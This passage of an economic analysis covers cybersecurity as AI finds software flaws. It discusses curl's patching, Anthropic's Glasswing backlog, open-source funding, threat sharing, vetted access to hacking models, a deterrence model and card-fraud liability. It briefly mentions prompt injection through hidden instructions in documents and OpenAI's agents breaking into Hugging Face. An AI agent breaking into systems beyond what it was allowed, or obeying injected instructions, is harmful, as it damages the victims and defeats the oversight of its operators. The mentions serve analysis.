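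Grants can fail for the same reason. If a foundation paid for the first week of checking, the largest firm would no longer need to, and the library would still get only one week. A grant adds protection only if it pays for work that no user would have funded.

If two firms would each gain $8,000 from a $5,000 fix, either would pay for it rather than go without, but each would prefer the other to pay. Both may therefore wait, leaving the flaw open to attackers. Varian also considered systems that are only as safe as their least careful member. Installing a fix is closer to that case, because one firm can write a patch for everyone but cannot install it on other firms' computers.

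### One flaw from discovery to installation

In September 2026, Luna Tong, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's new scanning service to find a serious flaw in curl. A malicious server could interrupt an upload and make curl delete a record from memory, then use that memory again. By then the server could have filled it with its own data. Tong showed that this could let the server run its own code on the victim's computer.

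In *A UAF turned RCE*, Stenberg (2026) considers a successful attack very unlikely. The victim would have to upload about 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server, and the attacker would need to know exactly how the victim's copy of curl used memory. A crash is more likely. The curl project still rated the flaw high severity, its first such rating since October 2023, according to The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026).

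| Step | Date in 2026 | Who did the work | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw and proving that it works | By September 15 | Tong at Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Confirming it | Within hours of the report | curl's security team | Partly customers who buy support from some maintainers |
| Writing and releasing the fix | October 14 | curl's maintainers | The same |
| Adding the fix to older versions | Mid-October | Stenberg | Customers with support contracts |
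| Packaging it for the Debian operating system | October | Debian's developers, mostly volunteers | Mostly nobody |
| Installing it | From October 14 | Every user | Every user |

The curl project paid no reward for the discovery because it had stopped paying for reports in February, but Anthropic got some publicity for its models. Stenberg and a few colleagues sell support for curl, so they have a contractual duty to some customers, and he also wants to protect the project's reputation. The newest version is a public good that anyone can have for free, but the support business charges companies that want to stay on an older version with all known flaws fixed. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*, counted 55 separate patches for three such releases.

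The release came 29 days after the report, although the team had cut its usual eight-week cycle to six. By then, every version since February 2025 had contained the flaw. Users of the current Debian release could install a corrected package, while the previous release was too old to contain the flaw. Companies that build curl into their products have to update those products themselves, and their customers then have to install the updates. The British survey showed that most firms have no policy of installing updates promptly.

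### The repair backlog

Most flaws that AI models find aren't handled as quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its strongest models to look for flaws in widely used software, and it records many of the findings in a public ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that, as of November 2, Anthropic had marked only 217 of the ledger's 7,349 entries as fixed. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), it had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. The remaining entries were duplicates, withdrawn findings and 193 that Anthropic had yet to report.

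The ledger probably undercounts repairs. On the same date, Anthropic's (2026) accompanying dashboard showed 5,087 findings reported to 680 projects and 629 patched. VulnCheck's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had already described a similar mismatch in September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German review of VulnCheck's figures, found that Anthropic's numbers did not support some of the criticism. It also noted that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products.

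Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight reported findings. In May, the dashboard had shown 1,596 reported and 97 patched, according to Openwall (2026), a site for security software and mailing lists. From May to November, Anthropic's count of reported findings rose by about 21 a day, and its count of patched findings by about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

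The backlog still overstates how much protection is missing, because many of the reported flaws may not be worth fixing quickly. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an outside check and warns that these may include false positives. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that severe. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic.

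Garrity is concerned that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. This is better evidence for his concern than the growing number of duplicates he cites from the ledger, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these duplicates as findings that match another of Anthropic's own.

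Checking candidate vulnerabilities is a second bottleneck. Six security companies working with Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates and confirmed 6,009 as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the reviewed findings to maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company's limited human capacity for checking as the constraint. In October, Anthropic began offering the scanner to any major open-source project that wants unreviewed reports. This gets reports out sooner but moves the work of checking from Anthropic to the maintainers.

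Companies that own their software seem to repair it faster. Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) covers Anthropic's own systems. An "issue" there may be much smaller than a flaw in a shared library, so the 18,000 figure isn't comparable with the 629 patches. The incentives clearly differ, though, because Anthropic gains from every repair to its own systems and can pay its staff to make them.

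According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws starting in January 2027. A deadline gives maintainers a reason to hurry and shortens the time in which an attacker could find the same flaw unnoticed. But curl took 29 days to handle its most urgent flaw in three years, so a project with fewer people could easily miss the deadline. Publication would then help attackers before users had a fix.

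### How curl's maintainers have coped

Early in 2026, curl's main problem with AI was reports of flaws that models had made up. The project ended its rewards for reporting flaws partly to stop such reports. They have almost disappeared since spring, and most reports now describe something real. Real reports are harder to deal with because the maintainers can't throw them away.

Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, told an audience in October that each report takes hours or days to assess and rarely contains a fix. For a while that month, about ten new reports arrived each day, which at four hours per report would have kept five people busy full-time. Easier discovery therefore creates its own externality, because a person with an AI model can produce a report with little effort and gets the credit if the flaw is real, while the maintainers do most of the work.

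In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) described curl's key maintainers as overloaded and announced that, from October 26, they would handle all but the most serious vulnerability reports in public. Outsiders could then help assess reports and write fixes. Attackers can also read the reports, which gives them slightly more time to exploit minor flaws. Stenberg accepted this because he saw no other way to keep up.

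A few days later, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported the results:

| The maintainers' verdict | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

One report was completely wrong, and following it would have created the vulnerability it described. Some reports came with an almost finished patch, but more often a person had to work out the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open on November 18. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality, except that they labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. He also wrote that curl might leave the program if the findings stayed this trivial.

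The public process has attracted help. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026* counted a record of more than 200 people whose code had gone into curl during the year, many with some help from AI tools. Five newcomers had each contributed at least ten changes. This is evidence against the simplest version of the free-riding argument, since volunteers came forward when the project made the work easy to find. But somebody has to review what they send. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* explained that by October the project had limited each contributor to two open submissions because quality was uneven.

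curl is also famous, and less visible projects may not find such volunteers. The current maintainers of Mbed TLS, a library that encrypts connections, will stop work on it in April 2027. Stenberg thinks a new team is unlikely to appear by then, in which case curl may have to drop support for the library.

### Who funds shared software

Large donations to shared software have tended to follow security scares. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed data on a large share of the world's secure websites. OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Within weeks, technology companies pledged more than $3 million over three years to OpenSSL and similar projects.

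In March 2026, as AI-written reports were piling up, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Governments also fund this work. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund put more than €20 million into about 60 projects, including curl, in its first two years.

These sums are tiny compared with estimates of the software's value. In *The Value of Open Source Software*, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024) calculated that writing the most widely used open-source software once would cost about $4.15 billion, and that the cost would be $8.8 trillion if every firm that uses it had to write its own version. The March grants equal about $1.40 for every $1 million of the larger figure.

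That comparison makes the shortfall look bigger than it is. The $8.8 trillion measures what firms save by not writing the software themselves, not what they would gain from another month of security work. Grants are also a small part of the support. GitHub, the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers estimated in 2024 that organizations put about $7.7 billion a year into open source, mostly as their employees' time. Much of this presumably goes to features that the employers want. Showing undersupply would require finding repairs that are worth more than they cost but that nobody makes. Fixing some of the serious flaws still open in Anthropic's ledger would probably qualify, but nobody has estimated the combined value of such repairs.

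AI can also write security proofs, which used to be too expensive for nearly all free software. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. On October 22, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs. Unlike a test, which checks only the inputs the tester tried, a proof covers every input within its limits, and a computer can check each step. For a library for RISC-V chips, for example, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

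Proofs could ease the burden on maintainers, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid, which saves people hours of work. Somebody still has to judge whether it proves the right property, and changes to the code may require a new proof. Proofs are also public goods, so it is still unclear who will pay for the next 123 libraries. In this case, the money came from a company that wants to show what its models can do.

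### Bono's model of shared warnings

Bono's *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) uses a model of an AI arms race to argue that markets undersupply shared warnings. The model starts with the chance that an attack on one system would succeed if neither side used AI. The attacker's AI multiplies the odds of success, and the defender's AI divides them.

The attacker's spending also weakens the firm's existing defenses. For example, an attacker can learn to avoid a detection tool or overwhelm the people who read its alerts. The more a firm relies on its defenses, the more an attacker gains by weakening them, so extra defense can give the attacker a reason to spend more.

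In an invented example, attacks at first succeed 20 percent of the time, or at odds of one to four. Defensive AI divides those odds by four, cutting the chance of success to about 6 percent. If the attacker's AI then doubled the odds, the chance would rise to 11 percent. If it also halved the defense's added strength, the chance would be about 17 percent, close to the original 20 percent.

Bono then considers a firm with many systems, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts, whose staff can examine only a limited number of signals (traces of an attack, such as an odd login). In the example, if the firm had to split its attention equally among ten systems, an attack on any one would succeed 16 percent of the time, even without any attacker AI. As the number of systems grows, the defense of each one shrinks toward zero. If the firm links its signals so that a trace on one system helps to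 detect attacks on all the others, each system keeps its full protection and an attack's chance of success stays at about 6 percent.

Bono writes that full linking completely neutralizes the attacker's advantage from having more systems to attack. This claim is about how much an extra unit of attack spending achieves compared with an extra unit of defense spending, and a firm with more systems can still be less safe than a firm with one. With ten systems, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 45 percent with linking, compared with 83 percent without it.

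The result also depends on attention being scarce. Bono allows for automated tools that handle more systems with little extra effort, and with such tools defense need not decline. AI that sorts alerts, like the system that helped Hugging Face discover its break-in, may therefore weaken his argument for linking.

Some attacks leave traces that only make sense when several organizations compare them, so no firm can recognize these attacks just by spending more on its own security. Bono argues that firms buy too little shared detection because each contributor receives only a small part of the benefit. He also argues that they buy too much private defense, because some of it only moves attackers to other firms.

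This result for many defenders is a conjecture, because Bono's model has one attacker and one defender. He did not derive what happens when many firms choose their own defenses and contributions. He also left out the cost of linking signals, which is needed to determine how much sharing is worth paying for. His claim about private defense is the weaker of the two because it holds only while attackers have to choose among targets.

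Markets have also found partial solutions. A large security company collects signals from all its customers and uses an attack on one to protect the rest, which it has a reason to do because it can charge for the service. But little of this information appears to reach the customers of rival companies. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared the paid intelligence of two leading vendors. For 22 groups of attackers that both vendors tracked, only 2.5 to 4 percent of one vendor's indicators, such as suspicious internet addresses, also appeared in the other's data.

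### Whether sharing bodies work

The US government runs a free program for exchanging threat indicators automatically. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in 2024 that the number shared through it fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing. That fits Varian's prediction that one member of a group tends to do most of the work.

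Volunteers have done somewhat better. More than 4,000 people joined the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition in 2020 to collect malicious web addresses. In *Helping Hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) found that the coalition mostly repackaged data that the security industry already had. It added more on pandemic-related threats, where other services had already listed only about 25 percent of its addresses when it published them, compared with 58 percent for its whole list.

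Unit 42 shared its findings about the July 2026 campaign with the Cyber Threat Alliance, which deals with free riding by requiring members to contribute a minimum amount of intelligence. This works for security companies, which have plenty to contribute. A similar rule would shut out small firms with no security staff, which have almost nothing to offer but most need warnings.

Warnings also help only if the recipients act on them. In an experiment reported in *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) told some network operators about flaws in their systems and left others uninformed. Detailed messages sent directly to the operators led an additional 11 percent to fix the problem, but most of those notified did nothing.

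## What is being supplied, and how fast

The research firm Gartner forecasts that buyers worldwide will spend about $247.5 billion on information security in 2026, 12.7 percent more than in 2025. *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner's 12.7% forecast*, a post on a personal blog, compares this forecast with vendors' own results. In July 2025, months before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign that used its model, Gartner (2025) had forecast growth of 12.5 percent. The attacks of the past year have therefore hardly changed the forecast, though the two growth rates may treat exchange rates differently.

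*AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey of security chiefs by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. Their spending grew 5 percent, after growing 4 percent the year before, and about seven in ten ranked AI first for new spending. In a survey of about 300 security leaders by the consultancy BCG, more than 80 percent were still raising budgets into 2027. But these budgets now also have to cover the company's own AI systems and the work of evaluating many new tools.

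As a rough benchmark, the Gordon-Loeb formula with b equal to 1 implies that a firm whose expected loss doubles should raise its extra spending by at least 41 percent. A rise of 12.7 percent would be the right response if expected losses had grown by at most 27 percent, and a rise of 5 percent if they had grown by at most 10 percent. So either most firms think their risk has grown only a little, or they are adjusting late. Spending is an imperfect measure of protection, though, because if AI makes each dollar of defense more effective, a firm could sensibly spend less and still be safer.

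### What the money buys

Gartner expects AI-enhanced products and services to make up 20 percent of security spending this year and 57 percent by 2030. Momentum Cyber's *Cybersecurity Market Review H1 2026* (2026) reports that security companies raised $7.5 billion in 383 deals in the first half of the year. It also reports $9.1 billion in mergers and acquisitions, but those mostly change who owns existing defenses.

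Much of the new "AI security" has little to do with autonomous AI attackers. Zorz (2026), in *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*, reports that most startups in this category are working to secure their customers' own AI agents. Gartner (2026) expects the market for securing AI to reach almost $4.8 billion in 2027, up 68.7 percent, which implies about $2.8 billion this year, or roughly 1 percent of all security spending. Startups that use AI to run a company's defenses are more relevant, and they tied for second place among seed deals (a startup's earliest funding rounds) in the third quarter. The total number of security seed deals fell for the second quarter in a row, while seed deals across the whole American market reached their highest level in about three years.

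Large vendors are gaining the most. Among 17 public security companies, the seven largest grew by a median of 25 percent and the seven smallest by 17 percent. Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and CrowdStrike took 61 percent of the added revenue, although one big acquisition inflates that share. Buyers who can't judge quality may be choosing famous names, or the large vendors may have better products. The three companies that specialize in finding and tracking known flaws did worse than their market in a year when a record number of flaws were discovered. Two grew by 11 percent or less and one shrank.

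At least one vendor now offers a guarantee that could help buyers identify good products. Root Evidence, which sells software for deciding which flaws to fix, reimburses customers up to $5 million, backed by its insurance partners, if an attacker uses a cataloged flaw that it failed to warn them about. The warranty is narrow. It presumably wouldn't cover a customer who got the warning but didn't act in time, or one whose attacker used a stolen password. A vendor could also avoid payouts by warning about every flaw, although Root Evidence's selling point is that it warns about few.

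### Restricted access to the strongest models

Anthropic and OpenAI both withhold their most capable hacking models from the general public and offer them to defenders they have vetted. Anthropic began this in April with Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI soon followed. In November, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as two forms of one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse, while security and biomedical organizations have to apply for Mythos.

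The lower tier of OpenAI's Daybreak program, Daybreak Blue, supports common defensive work with OpenAI's ordinary models. Daybreak Red gives approved organizations specialized models for more sensitive tasks. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), thousands of people in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using the program by September. The organizations included security companies, defense organizations and law enforcement.

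Two thousand organizations is a tiny share of those that need defending, but some of them sell to many others. OpenAI's partners have announced more than 35 products and services built on the Daybreak models. Firms without security staff will probably benefit from the models only through such offerings.

Restricting access gives defenders a head start of unknown length. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid review by a panel of experts, concludes that controlled access may give defenders more time but probably won't last as the technology spreads. The operator of the July campaign had already chosen a Chinese model with minimal safety controls. Safeguards can also hinder legitimate defenders who have not applied for access, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to process its attack data.

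### An open letter and a billion-dollar gift

On August 27, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The warning, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, urges every organization to treat defense as urgently as an ongoing incident. It calls on security companies to test their products continuously against the most capable models, governments to pay for the defense of essential services, and AI developers to provide "significant funding." The signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*.

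In Kunreuther and Heal's model, reassurance persuades only firms that would buy a defense if others did. The letter might reassure such firms a little, but its promises are weak because signatories lose nothing if they fail to act. Martin complains that AI companies advance their products quickly and then pause to write letters asking other people to deal with the consequences.

A week after the letter, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access, training, technical support and partnerships. It aims to have the subsidized access used within six months, by about early March 2027. The program starts in the United States. Those eligible include water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits, and the maintainers of open-source software. They can use the models to review old code, analyze suspicious activity, find and confirm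 flaws, and write and test fixes. A pilot with a nonprofit that shares warnings among state and local governments adds training and hands-on help.

A billion dollars is about 0.8 percent of six months of global security spending. Split evenly among the roughly 90,000 local governments in the United States, it would come to about $11,000 each. According to IANS, even companies with revenue of $100 million or less budget around $1 million a year for security. The gift may also cost OpenAI much less than $1 billion, since an AI company's list prices are usually well above the cost of serving one more customer.

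OpenAI's gift is some evidence, though not proof, that the market works, because the company saw a need and met it without a law. Software companies often charge poor customers less, and a utility that learns to use Daybreak may later pay full price. OpenAI also gains goodwill with the governments that are deciding how to regulate it, only weeks after its own agents broke into Hugging Face.

But the choice of recipients suggests the opposite. OpenAI picked organizations whose failures mostly hurt other people, such as the residents of a town that loses its water, and said that they lacked the budgets and expertise of large companies. This is close to a textbook externality. These organizations had been left out at the ordinary price, and the gift covers part of the gap for half a year, in an amount OpenAI chose, but the risk will continue after that.

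The gift could also pay for work that recipients would have done anyway, and then it would add little protection, as in Varian's model of free riding. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how many recipients had a security budget before the program, how many of the flaws they found they also fixed, and how many paid to continue afterwards. The last figure would be the most informative. If most recipients stayed on at full price, they probably lacked only information or a trial, whereas if most left, the market price was the obstacle and the undersupply would return when the subsidy ended.

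### How the speeds compare

Attackers have been getting faster at exploiting flaws for years. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, estimated that the average time between the release of a patch and attackers' first use of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to five days in 2023. Most of that fall came before AI agents could do much hacking. VulnCheck's review of 2025, published this January, found that attackers had used about 29 percent of newly exploited flaws on or before the day the flaws were made public, up from about 24 percent in 2024, so even firms that patch on the first day are too late for those.

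Defenders are slower than attackers. Verizon's 2025 breach report found that organizations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in the devices that connect their networks to the internet, and completely fixed only about 54 percent of those flaws.

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Building an exploit from a published flaw with AI help, in Murphy and Stone's test | Hours |
| Attackers' first use of a flaw after a patch, average in 2023 | 5 days |
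| Fixing curl's most serious flaw in three years, 2026 | 29 days |
| Organizations' repair of flaws in internet-facing devices, 2025 median | 32 days |
| Doubling of the length of hacking task that AI can finish, estimated in late 2025 | About 8 months |
| Raising two-factor login from 47 to 90 percent of British businesses, at the latest pace | About 6 years |

The eight-month doubling time is from AISI, which measures tasks by how long a human expert would need to do them. At that rate, task length would double nine times in the six years that two-factor login would take. Neither trend can be relied on to hold that long. AISI's estimate is a year old, and OpenAI's models have since beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. The British figure for two-factor login is based on a single year's rise of seven percentage points.

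According to experts convened by the National Academies, one reason for the gap is that attackers can use AI to scout targets, find flaws and write fraudulent messages in fewer steps, while defenders' work is harder to speed up. Checking alerts, coordinating a response and installing patches require several teams to agree, and a mistake can stop essential services. The experts also see a parallel with the late 1990s, when companies connected their computers to the internet much faster than they secured them. Better software practices, reporting rules and insurance came only after major incidents.

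One earlier defense spread quickly. When the nonprofit service Let's Encrypt began giving away website certificates in late 2015, browsers loaded about 40 percent of pages over encrypted connections. By early 2020 the share was about 80 percent. Certificates had been on sale for two decades, but now they were free and software could install and renew them automatically. Browsers had also begun to warn users about unencrypted sites. OpenAI's subsidy temporarily removes the price, but people still have to install most of the fixes.

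### When attack stops paying

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, October 2026) gives one answer to how fast a defender would have to be. In a Stackelberg game, one side moves first and the other responds after seeing the move. Here the defender first pays for two abilities, finding flaws and ending break-ins, and the attacker then decides how much effort to put into searching.

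Both sides race to find the same flaw. The defender finds it at a rate m, so the search takes 1/m on average. The attacker, who puts in effort a, finds it at a rate ra. The chance that the attacker gets there first is ra/(ra+m). He then keeps his access until the defender ends the break-in, which takes 1/μ on average, and he earns v for each unit of time. Each unit of effort costs him c, so his expected profit is

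(v/μ) × ra/(ra+m) − ca.

The first bit of effort is the most productive, and it earns vr/(mμ) per unit. If that is no more than c, the attacker does best to stay away. Attack therefore stops paying when

m × μ ≥ vr/c.

In an invented example, the defender takes on average a month to find the flaw and half a month to end a break-in, so m is 1, μ is 2 and their product is 2. The attacker earns $40,000 for each month of access. A unit of effort costs him $5,000 and would find the flaw in a month on average. The threshold is 8, so attacking is profitable, and at his most profitable level of effort the attacker finds the flaw first half the time. If the defender did both jobs twice as fast, the product would reach 8 and the attacker would give up.

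If AI cuts the cost of a unit of effort to $500, the threshold rises to 80. An attacker facing the original defender would then win 84 percent of the time. To deter the attacker, the defender would need to do both jobs more than six times as fast as at the start, finding the flaw in under five days and ending a break-in in two and a half days.

Majumdar and Chavan show that a defender may not want to pay for deterrence. If a break-in costs the defender $200,000 a month, deterring the $5,000 attacker is worthwhile as long as raising m by one costs no more than $12,500. For the $500 attacker, the limit is $1,250. Above the limit, the defender does better to accept some break-ins, though very cheap repair can still make deterrence worthwhile.

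AI can also make the defender's search cheaper. If it cuts both sides' search costs to a tenth, the case for deterrence through faster searching is as good as before. Provided that the defender was already paying to improve both search and repair, the cheapest way to deter is then to search ten times as fast and repair no faster, for about the same total cost. So cheap AI doesn't have to favor attackers, as long as defenders can get it on equally good terms. This is the best argument for the access programs. Small firms that the programs don't reach lose the chance to keep deterring attackers at about the same cost.

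When the defender's costs don't fall, speed of repair matters more. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, the attacker's cost is an eighth of its normal level, and the best plan puts all the new money into ending break-ins sooner. This plan costs the defender 38 percent less in total than one that can only improve the search.

Majumdar and Chavan modeled attacks on AI systems, such as hidden instructions in a document that an assistant reads, using illustrative numbers. They assume the defender removes a flaw as soon as it finds it, but for shared software, weeks can pass between finding a flaw and installing the fix, and attackers can still exploit the flaw during that time. They also assume the attacker gains month by month, which fits a spy better than a ransomware gang that wants one payment. In the ransomware attack that Unit 42 described, the agents needed under ten hours, so ending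 the break-in within two days would have been too late.

### The skeptics

Three sets of skeptics argue that the feared wave of damage has not arrived. Martin called the evidence that attackers had used AI to damaging effect "incredibly thin." He credits the AI companies for releasing their strongest models gradually, and argues that cost and limited access still considerably hinder attackers. He also says some security teams now feel overwhelmed by trivial flaws found by AI.

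Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl offer a different explanation in *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank. They argue that criminals innovate when their profits fall, and otherwise keep using whatever works. Ransomware took off in the late 2010s with techniques nearly a decade old, because gangs began to target organizations instead of individuals, specialized, and started using cryptocurrency to collect ransoms reliably. Lyne and MacColl think gangs have never been short of victims. When the Cl0p gang used one flaw to take data from more than a thousand organizations at once, it seems to have struggled to handle them all. If they are right, many newly discovered flaws would do little for criminals who already have more access than they can use.

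Lyne and MacColl expect AI to matter after attackers break in. One gang has used a language model to search stolen data for leverage in negotiations, and a marketplace for data from ransomware attacks opened in March 2026. If AI lets gangs deal with many more victims at once, it would remove the bottleneck that the argument relies on.

Their account also makes the current low use of AI by criminals less reassuring. If criminals haven't needed AI because old methods still pay, their low use of it reflects weak defenses. Stronger defenses would cut profits and give them a reason to adopt it. Some of that pressure may already exist, since the research firm Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments fell by about 35 percent in 2024, to around $814 million.

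The third argument is based on how few flaws attackers are known to have used, which Root Evidence (2026) put at 1.4 percent in May. Its larger study found confirmed exploitation of 3,769 of 253,912 recorded flaws, or 1.5 percent, and the company concluded that the predicted "vulnpocalypse" was not showing up in the data. Root Evidence sells tools for choosing which few flaws to fix, so it profits if customers believe that the others don't matter.

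Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) cites VulnCheck figures showing that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded this year by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025, while the share that attackers used stayed near 1.4 percent. If that share refers to each year's new flaws, attackers used about 1,400 of this year's flaws, compared with fewer than 700 of those from 2025. If the extra flaws that AI finds were mostly harmless, the share should have fallen. It could still rise, because attackers have had little time to use flaws published this autumn.

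That doesn't prove that attacks doubled, because one exploited flaw may lead to a single break-in or to thousands, and researchers may be getting better at noticing exploitation. Still, this figure supports the skeptics less than it appears to.

Martin, Lyne and MacColl also wrote before the American and Swiss warnings of November and December. Those warnings show that attackers are using agents successfully, but they contain too few figures to show a surge.

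### Data that would settle the question

A steady number of break-ins can have two opposite explanations. In a hypothetical example, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year on a group of firms and 2 percent succeed, which gives 20 break-ins.

| What happens next | Attempts | Share that succeed | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers have not adopted agents | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| They have, and defense keeps up | 4,000 | 0.5% | 20 |
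| They have, and defense does not keep up | 4,000 | 2% | 80 |

The first two rows have the same number of break-ins, and only the number of attempts distinguishes them. If the first row is true, a single change in criminals' habits would move the firms to the third. The usual figures count only successful break-ins that somebody noticed, so skeptics and their opponents can both cite them.

Researchers can count attempts with decoy servers that record what each visitor does. An agent can be told apart from a simple script because it will often try something different within seconds of failing, which the script can't do. AI developers could publish monthly counts of the accounts they ban for hacking. Anthropic's total of 832 in a year is hard to interpret without a trend. Nobody can produce such a count for open models that attackers run on their own machines.

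To find out whether the success rate is falling, testers would have to run the same agent against the same organizations every year, with permission. Running a newer agent alongside it would show whether defenses are improving as fast as the attackers' tools. If agents are in wide use and good defenses work, damage should rise first at poorly defended organizations and stay level at well-defended ones. If damage is flat at both, attackers probably haven't adopted agents yet.

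The British government's survey may give an early indication, but its latest edition came before most recorded AI-assisted attacks. A survey of businesses in late 2026 would cover the period of the FBI's and CISA's warnings, though it would still miss break-ins that businesses hadn't noticed.

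## Liability rules that changed behavior

Lawmakers can look at how firms reacted when earlier rules changed who pays for a loss. Most such rules rest on the principle that a loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to weigh the cost of prevention against the full loss. Anderson and Moore write in *Information Security Economics* that legal theorists have long known this, but that online risks still tend to fall on the wrong people.

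Suppose thieves take $100 a year from each of 10,000 bank customers, and the bank could stop them with a system that costs $200,000 a year. If the customers bear the loss, the bank gains nothing by buying the system, and 10,000 strangers are unlikely to get together and pay for it. If the bank has to refund the $1 million, it buys the system and saves $800,000 a year.

Liability changes behavior only if the victim can identify who should pay and prove the size of the loss. The liable party also has to know of a defense that works, or its payments will compensate victims without preventing anything. And it needs enough money to pay, since a company that would go bankrupt at $1 million has no more reason to prevent a $10 million loss than a $1 million one.

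### Cash machines

In the best-known case, which opens Anderson's 2001 paper, American banks usually had to refund disputed cash machine withdrawals, while British banks could refuse. Today an American customer who reports a lost card within two business days can lose at most $50. The limit is $500 for slower reports, and there may be no limit for customers who ignore a fraudulent transaction on their statement for more than 60 days. Customers therefore still have a reason to report quickly, which only they can do.

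British bank customers who disputed withdrawals risked prosecution. In 1994 a court convicted John Munden, a police officer, of attempted fraud for disputing several withdrawals, and he did not clear his name until 1996. Anderson and Moore suggest that British bank staff became lazy and careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. Anderson adds that epidemics of fraud eventually ended the banks' complacency.

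Liability seems to have made American banks spend their security money better without spending more. One plausible reason is that a bank that has to investigate complaints learns how thieves get in. But the evidence comes from comparing a few countries that differed in many other ways, and Anderson's paper gives no fraud rates.

### Chip cards

In 2011 and 2012, American card networks announced a change in who would pay for fraud in shops. At the time, the bank that issued a card usually bore the loss when a thief used a copy of it. Chip cards are very hard to copy because the chip produces a new code for each purchase. From October 1, 2015, the merchant would pay if the bank had issued a chip card but the shop had no terminal that could read it. The bank would still pay if both or neither had adopted chips. This was a private rule, not a law, and it took effect five years later for gas stations.

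Hayashi reports in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (2025) that chip cards used in chip terminals rose from less than 5 percent of in-person card payments in 2015 to nearly 90 percent in 2022, excluding prepaid cards. According to Mastercard figures in PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Fraud Costs Dropped 54% Since (EMV) October 2015* (2016), counterfeit fraud costs fell 54 percent over a year at retailers that had finished or nearly finished switching to chip terminals. But thieves with copied cards could go to shops that hadn't switched, so the drop at those retailers is weak evidence about total counterfeit fraud.

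Hayashi's longer-term debit card figures are less encouraging. They separate networks that traditionally relied on signatures, such as Visa and Mastercard, from those that relied on PINs.

| Fraud per $100 spent in person with debit cards | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, signature networks | 9.0 cents | 9.1 cents |
| Counterfeit cards, PIN networks | 3.2 cents | 1.7 cents |
| Lost or stolen cards, signature networks | 1.6 cents | 4.5 cents |
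| Lost or stolen cards, PIN networks | 1.1 cents | about 1.6 cents |

In Australia and France, counterfeit fraud cost only about 0.1 cents per $100 in 2021. The US rate may be higher partly because American cards kept their magnetic stripes. Criminals copy the stripe with hidden readers, make a card with a damaged chip, and use it at a terminal that falls back to reading the stripe. The signature networks also never required a PIN, and they dropped the signature in 2018, so anyone can use a stolen card. The figures cover only debit cards, mostly from large banks, and the figures for credit cards could differ.

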